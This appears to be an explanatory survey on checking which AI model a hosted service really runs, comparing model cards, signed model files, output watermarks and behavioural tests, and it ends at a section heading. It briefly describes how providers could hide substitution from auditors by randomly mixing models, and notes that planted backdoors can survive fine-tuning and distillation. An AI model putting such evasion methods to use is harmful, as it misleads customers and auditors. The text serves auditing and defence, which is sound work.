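# Verifying which AI model is deployed: watermarks, model cards, behavioural tests, output monitoring and structural checks compared

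## What it means for a deployed model to be the one it claims to be

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model, and the company returns answers under the model's name. Verifying a deployed model means checking whether the named model is the one producing those answers. Customers care because they chose the model for its abilities, its price or the terms on which the company handles their data. Researchers need to know which model produced a result in order to repeat it.

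The company that built a model is often not the company that runs it for the customer. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a market where hosting firms, resellers and aggregators stand between the developer and the user. (An aggregator sells access to many models through one address and forwards each request to one of dozens of deployments.) The customer specifies a model by name, which is only a string of characters, and gets text in return. Any firm along the way can save money by running something cheaper, or can serve the wrong thing by mistake.

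Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave outputs that did not match those from Meta's own weights, while *Forty Questions* (2026) matched 92 of 96 services to the model they claimed to serve. The two studies covered different services and used different tests. The first tested whether a service's answers had exactly the same distribution as the original model's, while the second looked for the known model whose answers were closest. A slightly degraded copy of the right model can fail the first test and pass the second, and whether it counts as the right model depends on what the buyer understood the name to mean.

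### What runs when a model answers

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that together with its architecture (the layout of the calculation) determine what it computes. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights that the developer saved at one moment, stored as one or more files. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (128,256 tokens for Llama 3), and the serving software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. Because of this draw, called sampling, the same model can answer the same question in different ways, so a difference between two answers does not by itself prove that they came from different models.

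The provider, whoever runs the endpoint (the network address that receives requests), can change what a user gets in several ways. It can put a system prompt before the user's text, containing instructions the user may never see. It can fine-tune the model, which changes the checkpoint's weights through further training. It can quantize the model, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. It can also serve a different model, perhaps a student made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (the teacher).

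Even when everyone is honest, model names don't correspond one-to-one with checkpoints. Bruckner notes that aggregators routinely list the same weights as a dated snapshot, a free tier, an alias for the latest version, and variants with different reasoning settings. The alias can later point to different weights without a change of name. In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as both Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone else.

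Advertised settings are no more reliable for identifying a model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) treats the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as a property of the deployment rather than the weights. A model codenamed Ox Alpha, which appeared anonymously in August 2026, offered a window of 1,048,576 tokens. Days later, its developer revealed it as GLM-5.3-Flash, with a window of 1,310,720 tokens.

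### Four claims in one name

"This is model X" can make at least four claims.

The *file claim* is that the provider holds the same checkpoint as the developer, number for number. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short values that change if even one bit of the file changes. The verifier (whoever is checking) has to agree on a file format first, because the same numbers saved in another format give a different hash. The claim covers only the stored file, so it could be true even if the provider runs a different one.

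The *computation claim* is that this answer was computed with those weights. It covers only that answer, so it may not hold for another one produced a minute later. It also doesn't specify the prompt, sampling settings or serving software, all of which affect what the weights produce.

The *distribution claim* is that the endpoint gives the same answers with the same probabilities as a reference, which is either a trusted copy of X or trusted samples from it. Gao and colleagues formalise this as π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y, where π is a distribution over prompts, and P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are the probabilities that the reference and the endpoint, respectively, answer x with y. The claim does not refer to the model's weights, and it holds relative to a choice of prompts, a maximum answer length and a set of sampling settings.

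The *descent claim* is that the model comes from X through training or conversion. People disagree about what counts as descent, and Cisco, the networking company, has published a definition to settle the matter, called the Model Provenance Constitution. Under this definition, two models are linked if and only if a causal chain leads from the weights of one to the weights of the other. The chain can involve training from the other model's checkpoint, distilling it, quantizing, pruning, merging or reformatting its weights, copying it byte for byte, or any sequence of these steps, however long.

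Cisco also lists eight resemblances that do not count:

- An independent reproduction. Open LLaMA has the architecture and tokenizer of Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch.
- Another size in the same family, such as Llama-2-7B beside Llama-2-13B.
- The same family design with separate training on a different body of text, such as T5 and mT5.
- Separate training runs from the same random seed.
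- Architectures on which different teams converged.
- Matching dimensions that arose by different routes.
- A shared vocabulary without any transfer of weights.
- A shared training objective.

Belonging to the same product family is not the same as descent. Xi can show from token counts that an anonymous model shares a tokenizer with a known one, and treats this as evidence of family and generation. But under Cisco's definition, a shared tokenizer alone does not establish a link.

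As evidence that one model derives from another, Cisco accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the checkpoints, or authoritative outside analysis. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds that provenance is a fact about causal history, while a fingerprint (a distinguishing trait that a verifier measures) is only a signal of it. In doubtful cases Cisco labels the pair independent, because a mistaken link can lead to a licensing accusation, whereas other reviews may still catch a missed one. This default suits licensing better than security. Planted backdoors can survive fine-tuning and can pass from teacher to student, as the paper points out, so someone looking for an inherited backdoor would probably rather follow up a few false leads than miss a real link.

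### The claims on five hard cases

The table applies all four claims to five services, each of which advertises itself as X.

| What the service runs | Same file as X | Answer computed with X's weights | Same distribution as X | Descends from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantized copy | No | No | No, though the gap can be tiny | Yes |
| The same weights under a new system prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
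| A fine-tuned version | No | No | No | Yes |
| A distilled student | No | No | Not in practice | Yes, if the distillation was formal |
| X, with one request in five going to another model | Yes, for its copy of X | For four answers in five | No | Only for X's share, unless the other model is a relative |

The quantized copy is the mildest case and perhaps the most disputed. It computes with rounded numbers, so strictly it is neither the same file nor the same computation as the original, though it is clearly descended from it. How much its outputs change depends on the rounding. Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and with watermarked ones, using about ten samples for each of 25 prompts. Their best test detected the altered versions with a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker against the 16-bit version. A provider can also correct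 its claim by stating the precision, since "X at 8 bits" can be true in all four senses if the reference is the 8-bit file.

A new system prompt can change a model's outputs, sometimes completely, but it leaves the weights file, the computation and the model's lineage unchanged. The model's output distribution given its *whole* input is also unchanged, but the user sees only part of that input. A verifier comparing the service with a reference copy of the model will find that they match if both receive the hidden prompt, but without access to that prompt may wrongly accuse an honest provider.

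Anthropic planned something close to this for Claude Fable 5. According to the original system card, quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would quietly make the model less useful when users asked for help building frontier language models, an estimated 0.03% of traffic. It would do this by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (fixed adjustments to the model's internal activity) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The model's name would have stayed the same. Changing the prompt leaves the computation claim true, but adding weights makes it false, even though the original weights file is unchanged. Willison also recorded that researchers protested and that, within days, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden measures with a visible switch to another model.

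Even a little fine-tuning can break the distribution claim. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples at a very low learning rate. After a single pass of 42 steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. The descent claim stays true however long fine-tuning continues, so on its own it is very little evidence of how a model behaves now.

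The distilled student has its own weights, perhaps in a different architecture, and takes nothing from X except outputs. If a student imitated its teacher perfectly, the distribution claim would be true but the file and computation claims would both be false. Cisco's definition counts the student as a descendant, but Chang and colleagues report that training on synthetic data alone, unlike formal distillation, does not create a link. NVIDIA, for example, documents the use of Alibaba's Qwen models in its synthetic data pipelines, but that use alone does not give the resulting models Qwen ancestry. This distinction looks hard to maintain, because both procedures can train one model on text that another wrote, and it may be impossible to tell from the finished weights which name the developer gave the procedure.

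Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write a mixed service's output distribution as Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the advertised model's distribution, R is the other model's, and ε is the fraction of requests sent to the other model. They call ε = 1 substitution and anything between 0 and 1 dilution. For the mixed service here, ε is 0.2. The measure that Gao and colleagues use shows why dilution is harder to detect. It turns each answer into a list of features, averages the lists for each service, and squares the distance between the two averages. The diluted service's average lies only a fraction ε of the way from P's average to R's, so the squared distance is ε² of what it would be under full substitution, or 4% when ε is 0.2. A dishonest provider may mix models for this reason, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists random mixing among the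 ways to hide from an auditor.

A provider can also mix models honestly. When Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Software developers have to opt in to this fallback, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a field in each response then names the model that produced it. After one switch, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The endpoint as a whole therefore doesn't have Fable 5's distribution, but the label on each answer can still be correct. The label gives the customer a clear computation claim, backed only by the provider's word.

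### Glukhov's argument that identity is a convention

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property, a thesis given in the paper's full title. Glukhov also argues that people who talk about "the same model" rarely say which kind of sameness they mean.

Glukhov starts by observing that engineers name models, number their versions and roll them back when something breaks. Annex VIII of the European Union's AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". Both presuppose a criterion for when two trained models count as the same model, which Glukhov looks for first in behaviour and then in internal structure.

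Behavioural tests can show that two models differ but can never show that they are the same, because the tests cover a finite number of inputs. Two models can agree on every input tested and differ on the next. Glukhov supports this with the universal approximation theorem, which holds that neural networks can approximate practically any continuous function, so some network will always match the original on the tests and differ from it elsewhere. On this account, ordinary software avoids the problem because a specification fixes its behaviour in advance, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from data.

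Structure is too strict a criterion of identity because equivalent models can differ in structure. An engineer can reorder a network's units without changing its outputs. Engineers can also rotate the space in which the network represents tokens with the same result, provided the rotation preserves the inner products that the calculation relies on. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, removes further differences of scale and uniform shift. Two files may thus differ in nearly every number and still compute the same function.

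Some would certify the training process rather than the model itself. Glukhov replies that someone would still have to decide when two training runs have produced the same system.

Glukhov therefore argues that anyone who makes an identity claim should state which equivalence relation it uses and whether it concerns function, structure or process. A functional claim must specify the region of inputs and outputs it covers. A structural claim needs a "gauge fix", a rule that picks one representative from all the sets of weights that compute the same function. A process claim needs criteria for when two runs count as the same and when a deviation requires justification. A quantized model may then match the original's behaviour within a tolerance but differ in structure, and Glukhov accepts a hierarchy of equivalences, none of them definitive.

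The demand is a good one, and some auditors already meet it. Zhang and colleagues don't count changes of temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) as violations, because a gateway that bills by the token earns nothing extra from them. They state this exclusion explicitly, so a customer who disagrees with it can object.

The premises are weaker than they look, though. The approximation theorem shows that for any given test, some impostor passes it, but not how likely a verifier is to meet one. A cheap substitute that nobody designed to deceive will usually differ from the claimed model on many prompts, and a modest sample will show it. Glukhov's worry does apply to deliberate tampering. If a doctored model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a verifier who draws 10,000 prompts at random has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The contrast with ordinary software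 is also one of degree. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, but there are far too many to try. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10^255 texts of 50 tokens.

Functions can also be compared through their internal steps, not just their outputs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for two programs that run the same model. Its tool, Emerge, first aligns the inputs and weights, for example by detecting that one program stores a weight matrix as the transpose of the other's. It then searches for pairs of intermediate steps with matching values, proposes a general rule that would make each pair equal, checks the rule, and works forward until it has matched the final outputs. A logic solver checks some of the rules formally, but rules involving opaque blocks of optimised code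 are checked with randomised tests, so the result is not an end-to-end proof. It is still much stronger evidence than agreement on a list of prompts. The method requires the weights and the code, and it is designed for two implementations of one model, not for two separately trained models. It also found eight previously unknown implementation problems, which developers confirmed. Such problems can make a program compute the wrong function even when it loads the right model file.

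Identical model files, run by equivalent software on the same inputs with the same settings, give the same output distribution apart from small numerical noise. Different files may also compute the same function, so a mismatch between files does not prove a difference in behaviour. Matching structure is therefore a sufficient but not a necessary condition for functional sameness, and a sufficient condition is all a customer needs to check whether a host runs the published checkpoint.

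Closeness within a tolerance is also not an equivalence relation, a difficulty Glukhov does not discuss. An equivalence relation must be transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But a provider could ship twenty small updates, each within tolerance of the one before, and end up with a model far from the original. Comparing every version with one fixed reference solves this problem. Descent is not an equivalence relation either, because a parent model does not descend from its child.

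None of this establishes one true identity for a model, but it does suggest that treating identity as a convention does not make every claim about it equally valid. Bruckner takes the functional view that a provider who could match X's output distribution on arbitrary prompts would in effect be running X. That seems fair for somebody who only wants X's answers, but it is irrelevant to somebody enforcing a licence on X's weights. Once a verifier has chosen the claim that suits the purpose, whether it is true is a question of fact.

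### Errors and access

Every check can go wrong in two ways:

- A false positive is an alarm about an honest endpoint.
- A false negative is a pass for an endpoint that serves something else.

Zhang and colleagues tested for dilution at ε = 0.3, using model pairs whose answers differ enough to be told apart. Their audit caught the dilution 85% of the time on average, a false-negative rate of 15%, and had a false-positive rate of 1.7%. An auditor who ran such a check on 1,000 honest endpoints would wrongly accuse about 17 of them. "Positive" has the opposite sense in work on model descent, where it means that a link was found, so Cisco counts a false positive when unrelated models are declared related.

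How small the errors can get depends on what the verifier can see. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. For deployed models four levels are more useful:

- Text only: the verifier sends prompts and reads the answers.
- Log-probabilities: the endpoint also returns the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens.
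- Weights: the verifier can open the checkpoint file.
- Control of the hardware: the verifier can govern or inspect the machine while it computes.

Text alone can refute the distribution claim but never fully establish it. Log-probabilities allow the same comparison with fewer queries, since the verifier reads probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. With access to the weights, the verifier can check the file claim and much of the descent claim. This access does not settle the computation claim, because the server may later load a different file from the one the auditor received.

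## Model cards and signed model records

The easiest evidence to get about a deployed model is its developer's documentation. For most models this is a model card, which describes the model's purpose, performance and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed these cards as records of one or two pages to accompany each released model. They were worried about models being misused rather than about one model being swapped for another. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis software made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and what documentation existed gave buyers little warning.

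### What a card contains

The original template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its main requirement is that developers report performance separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of traits such as age and gender.

A model card identifies the model in a few lines under "model details", where the developer gives its own name and the model's date, version, type and licence. Mitchell and colleagues asked for the version so that readers could match known bugs to the right release. The template has no field for a file hash, a parent model or the address of a service, and it allows companies to withhold proprietary training techniques.

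The largest developers now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, which are mostly about safety. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared these documents for five leading models, then read 100 ordinary model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 headings. Mamirov and colleagues also observe that developers rarely update the documentation when they change the model, which matters more for identification than the inconsistent headings do.

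### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models (which it calls "providers") to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53(2) exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the duties applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

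Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission offers a *Model Documentation Form* for this purpose. Two of the form's fields directly concern the model's identity.

A developer that has modified or fine-tuned an earlier general-purpose model must name that model under "model dependencies" and specify the version if there are several. Companies that build on the modified model should receive this information without asking, and regulators can request it.

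Under "model authenticity", the developer gives evidence of the model's provenance, "where available". The suggested evidence is a secure hash for a model whose files the developer distributes, or the endpoint's URL for a service. The URL helps a customer avoid an impostor's website, but the model behind it can change while the address stays the same. A hash is much better evidence, but this field goes only to regulators, so the form doesn't entitle a company that has downloaded the model to receive the hash. The form doesn't go to ordinary chatbot users.

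### How complete the documentation is

Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found cards for 67.04% of them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models there, 29.6% had a machine-readable tag naming a base model and 7.1% had one naming training datasets. Some models have no base model to declare, so the 29.6% figure is not a compliance rate. But an empty field looks the same whether the developer trained the model from scratch or didn't fill it in.

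Documentation is also incomplete for models that people download. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a tool on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool turns each model's page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model's components and sources. Every inventory had all the required fields, but the file format requires only enough to identify a model. Information about limitations, safety risks and responsible use was sparse or missing.

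Big developers' scores depend heavily on who is scoring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. The fall may be partly due to the method, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added new companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. The index gave xAI 14 out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues, publishing in the same month, gave it about 80%. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks for safety evaluations and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues give a large share to training data, computing resources and the model's use after release.

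Neither score is a good measure of whether a customer could identify the model. Mamirov and colleagues give the version, its history and the model's dependencies a combined four points out of 100, so a developer could score 96 without naming the version or the parent model. Wan and colleagues have separate indicators for dependencies, the versioning protocol, the change log and the quantization that customers receive, but these are only four of their 100 indicators.

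### From the card to the endpoint

Suppose that a developer has filled in everything. A customer who uses the card to work out what an endpoint is running still relies on three premises:

1. The card is true.
2. The card describes these weights, meaning one particular checkpoint.
3. The endpoint serves these weights.

Together they imply that the endpoint runs a model with the properties listed on the card. The first two can fail without anyone writing an outright falsehood, as two well-documented cases show.

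### Composer 2 and its unnamed parent

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, launched a coding model named Composer 2. Its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), served much the same purpose as a model card. The post credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, but Cursor did not name that model.

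*Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a VentureBeat article, reports that a developer who posts as Fynn identified the underlying model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays the messages passing between an application and a server. One request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

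Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, admitted that "it was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the post, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

Cursor made a full disclosure later that month in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Cursor chose it after comparing candidate models on coding knowledge, ability to track a program's state, ability to predict Cursor's own code, and efficiency. It then trained Kimi further on a large body of mostly code before the reinforcement learning. In April, the launch post still did not name the base.

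Accounts differ on how much of Composer 2 comes from Kimi. VentureBeat reported Robinson's estimate as a quarter of the total computing used to build the model, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported it as a quarter of the pretraining. These are different quantities because the total also includes reinforcement learning. The share doesn't affect the claim that Composer 2 descends from Kimi, because Cursor trained it from Kimi's checkpoint.

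The launch post could mislead even though its statements about training were true. The first premise therefore has to be that the card is both true and complete on whatever the customer cares about. A company with a rule against Chinese-developed models would have learned nothing relevant from the post. If regulators treat Cursor as the developer of a general-purpose model, it would have to list Kimi K2.5 under "model dependencies" on the EU form.

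The identifier that revealed the link to Kimi was only a name someone had typed. Chang and colleagues would leave a model unclassified if naming were the only evidence of its parent. The identifier also gave an incomplete history. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which omits the continued pretraining. But Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's model in an internal label unless the label was accurate, and it confirmed the connection almost immediately. Without a confirmation, someone with both sets of weights could compare them directly.

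### Llama 4 Maverick and its leaderboard score

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison quoted, included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. Testers soon reported that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms.

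LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model customised for human preference. It also added the released version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

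The fall from second to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that the gaps between models on the leaderboard are often marginal, and the experimental version ranked only fifth once LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of its answers. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly. But Meta didn't note that the result didn't apply to the model people could download. The second premise failed because the score belonged to one checkpoint and the public got another with almost the same name.

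Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, gave another explanation for the uneven quality that users reported. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that services would need several days to get them running properly. By his account, the services had the right weights but faulty software. Both explanations could be true, and a user who got a disappointing answer couldn't have told which applied.

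A card's benchmark scores don't help much in verifying which model is deployed, because a score also depends on how the tester marks the answers. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A", its overall score for Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43. A customer who reran the test under the old rules and compared the result with the new score could have suspected substitution, although the model had not changed.

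A model card cannot verify the third premise, because a reseller can link to the developer's accurate card while running something else. All 11 Llama services that failed the test by Gao and colleagues could have done this.

### Hashing and signing a model file

Cryptography can replace some of this trust, starting with the files. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a standard format for signing models. A publisher who uses it takes four steps:

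1. Compute a cryptographic hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. SHA-256 is a common choice of hash function.
2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. One signature covers the whole list, so replacing a single file or editing a single entry makes the check fail.
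4. Publish the signature as a separate file alongside the model.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, as it explains in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). Publishers who don't want to look after a long-term key can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Its certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a key to the signer's identity, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a public log then records the signing. Entries can be added to the log but not deleted, so publishers can check it for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

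A customer who downloads the model repeats the hashing and compares the results with the manifest. The customer's software then uses the signer's public key to check the manifest's signature, and checks whose key it is. With Sigstore, the software also confirms that the log contains the signing event.

It is easy to forget to check who signed a model. An attacker can alter the model and sign the altered files with a different key, and the signature will be valid. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the identity that the customer expects and the service that vouches for it. According to the software's documentation, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, it can also produce unsigned hashes. These will expose a corrupted download, but an attacker who can replace the model can usually replace the hashes too.

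If every check passes, the customer knows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. If nobody has stolen the key, this establishes the file claim and identifies the publisher. The signature doesn't cover altered copies, even when the changes are legitimate. A host that quantizes the model has to sign the new files itself, and the customer then has to trust the host that they came from the original.

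The signature can also cover the card if the card is in the same folder as the weights, as it normally is on Hugging Face. That helps with the second premise, because it shows which weights the publisher issued with the card. If Meta had published a hash of the checkpoint behind its LMArena score, anyone could have compared it with the released files and seen that they differed. But the signature doesn't help with the first premise, because it will verify even if the card the publisher signed is full of errors.

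Hashes don't reveal descent either, because the hash of a further-trained model has no recognisable relation to its parent's. Cursor could have signed Composer 2, and every check would have passed without revealing that it was built on Kimi. One remedy is to make the record during training instead of afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe a system, AIBoMGen, that does this and produces a signed inventory of the datasets, the computing environment and the file hashes. If such a record included the starting checkpoint, the parent would be hard to leave out, though customers would have to trust whoever operated the recording system.

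NVIDIA writes that signing lets security teams "prove the integrity of every model in use". That is fair for a company that verifies the files and loads them on its own machines, because it controls the files between those two steps. A customer who only queries an endpoint has no files to hash. Signatures are public, so a provider can show a valid one for model X while running model Y. Ruling this out requires evidence tied to the computation.

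## Watermarks in outputs and in weights

Customers who query an endpoint do at least have its answers. A watermark is a distinguishing signal that someone deliberately adds to a model or its outputs, so it can reach the customer inside those answers. Researchers use the word for three quite different things:

- A *sampling watermark* is a statistical pattern that the serving software adds as it picks each token. The weights stay as they were.
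- A *trigger mark* is a secret prompt and a matching response that the developer trains into the model.
- A *weight watermark* is a statistical pattern that the developer trains into the model, so that it appears in the text even if the serving software does nothing special.

Terminology varies, and Liu and colleagues found the same trigger technique called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". The difference between types of watermark matters more than their names, because a sampling watermark depends on whoever runs the software, while trigger marks and weight watermarks are part of the weights.

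### The red-green scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known sampling watermark, the red-green scheme. It adds a few steps to the choice of each token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.
2. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens of the text, and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
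3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

The same key and preceding tokens always give the same lists, so anyone with the key can work out which tokens in a text were green, without access to the model.

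Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ before the software rescales the weights to sum to one. If the green tokens had a total probability of p, they end up with pe^δ / (pe^δ + 1 − p). With δ = 2, a green share of 25% becomes 71%. The bonus has much less effect when one token is almost certain. Suppose a model gives "Obama" a 99% chance after "Barack", "Obama" is red, and a quarter of the remaining 1% is green. "Obama" still gets about 97%. This protects the sense of the text, but predictable passages carry very little of the watermark as a result.

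To check a text of L tokens, the verifier recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A writer without the key picks green tokens only by luck, with probability γ each time. If these picks are independent, the count has a mean of γL and a variance of γ(1 − γ)L. The test statistic z is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds the mean:

z = (green count − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

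An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If it has 80, then z = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text would score this high about once in 2 million times. The exact binomial calculation, which *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) sets out, gives about once in 450,000. Both rates are well below the approximation's rate at the common threshold of z = 4, which is about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts.

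These odds assume that tokens are independent, which is not true of repeated text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name twenty times gets twenty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. Even that may not be enough, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, because language favours some sequences over others. A careful verifier would test the detector on plenty of unmarked text before accusing anyone.

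Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme by having OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, continue news articles for about 200 tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 99.4% of the marked texts at δ = 2 and 72.9% at δ = 1. The misses were typically predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

### Watermarks in commercial services

The bonus δ distorts the model's probabilities, which a company with millions of users would rather avoid. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models. It keeps the probabilities as they are and changes how the software samples tokens from them.

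The method picks each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, using a function that depends on the key and the previous four tokens. It then pairs the candidates at random and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, breaking ties at random. A second function scores the four that remain, a third scores the last two, and the winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes all the scores for a finished text and averages them, and this average tends to be higher for marked text than for unmarked text.

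When each match has exactly two candidates, the chance of choosing each token, averaged over the random seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. Google compared user ratings on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. The version it tested makes repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied. A verifier who compares many answers from a marked endpoint with answers from an unmarked reference could in principle detect the reduced variety, even though the weights are identical.

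SynthID-Text also needs the model to have more than one plausible next token. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less room to embed the watermark.

European law has since given other companies a reason to add watermarks. The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code for meeting them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), companies following the code should add an imperceptible watermark to generated content, except text under 200 tokens. Files such as images and PDFs can also carry signed metadata, but free-form text can't.

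Anthropic signed the code and chose a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, as it explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI was still watermarking mostly images and audio in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

### Why one mark can cover several models

These laws and codes are meant to help people recognise AI-generated text, and a watermark can do that without identifying the model. The red-green scheme and SynthID-Text work with any language model, because they need only a key and the model's list of next-token probabilities. A company can use the same sampler and key for every model it sells. If somebody else runs one of those models without the sampler, the text has no watermark.

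A detected sampling watermark is therefore evidence that somebody with the key ran the sampler. It doesn't establish any of the four claims people can make by naming a model, which concern the file, the computation, the distribution and descent. It narrows down which model was used only if the verifier knows which models the key holder marks.

A text watermark does little to show which Claude model is deployed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, and includes access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic writes that its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. A reseller who charged for Opus 5.5 but served Haiku 4.5 would still deliver text with a genuine Claude watermark, as would an honest service that fell back from Fable 5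 to Opus 4.8.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* makes the same point about watermarks in general, calling them "provider-centric" and unsuited to users who want to check a model's identity. A developer could give each model its own key so that a detector could tell them apart. This would help against a reseller who has no access to the keys, but not against the developer, who could run any model with any key.

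### Secret prompts and responses

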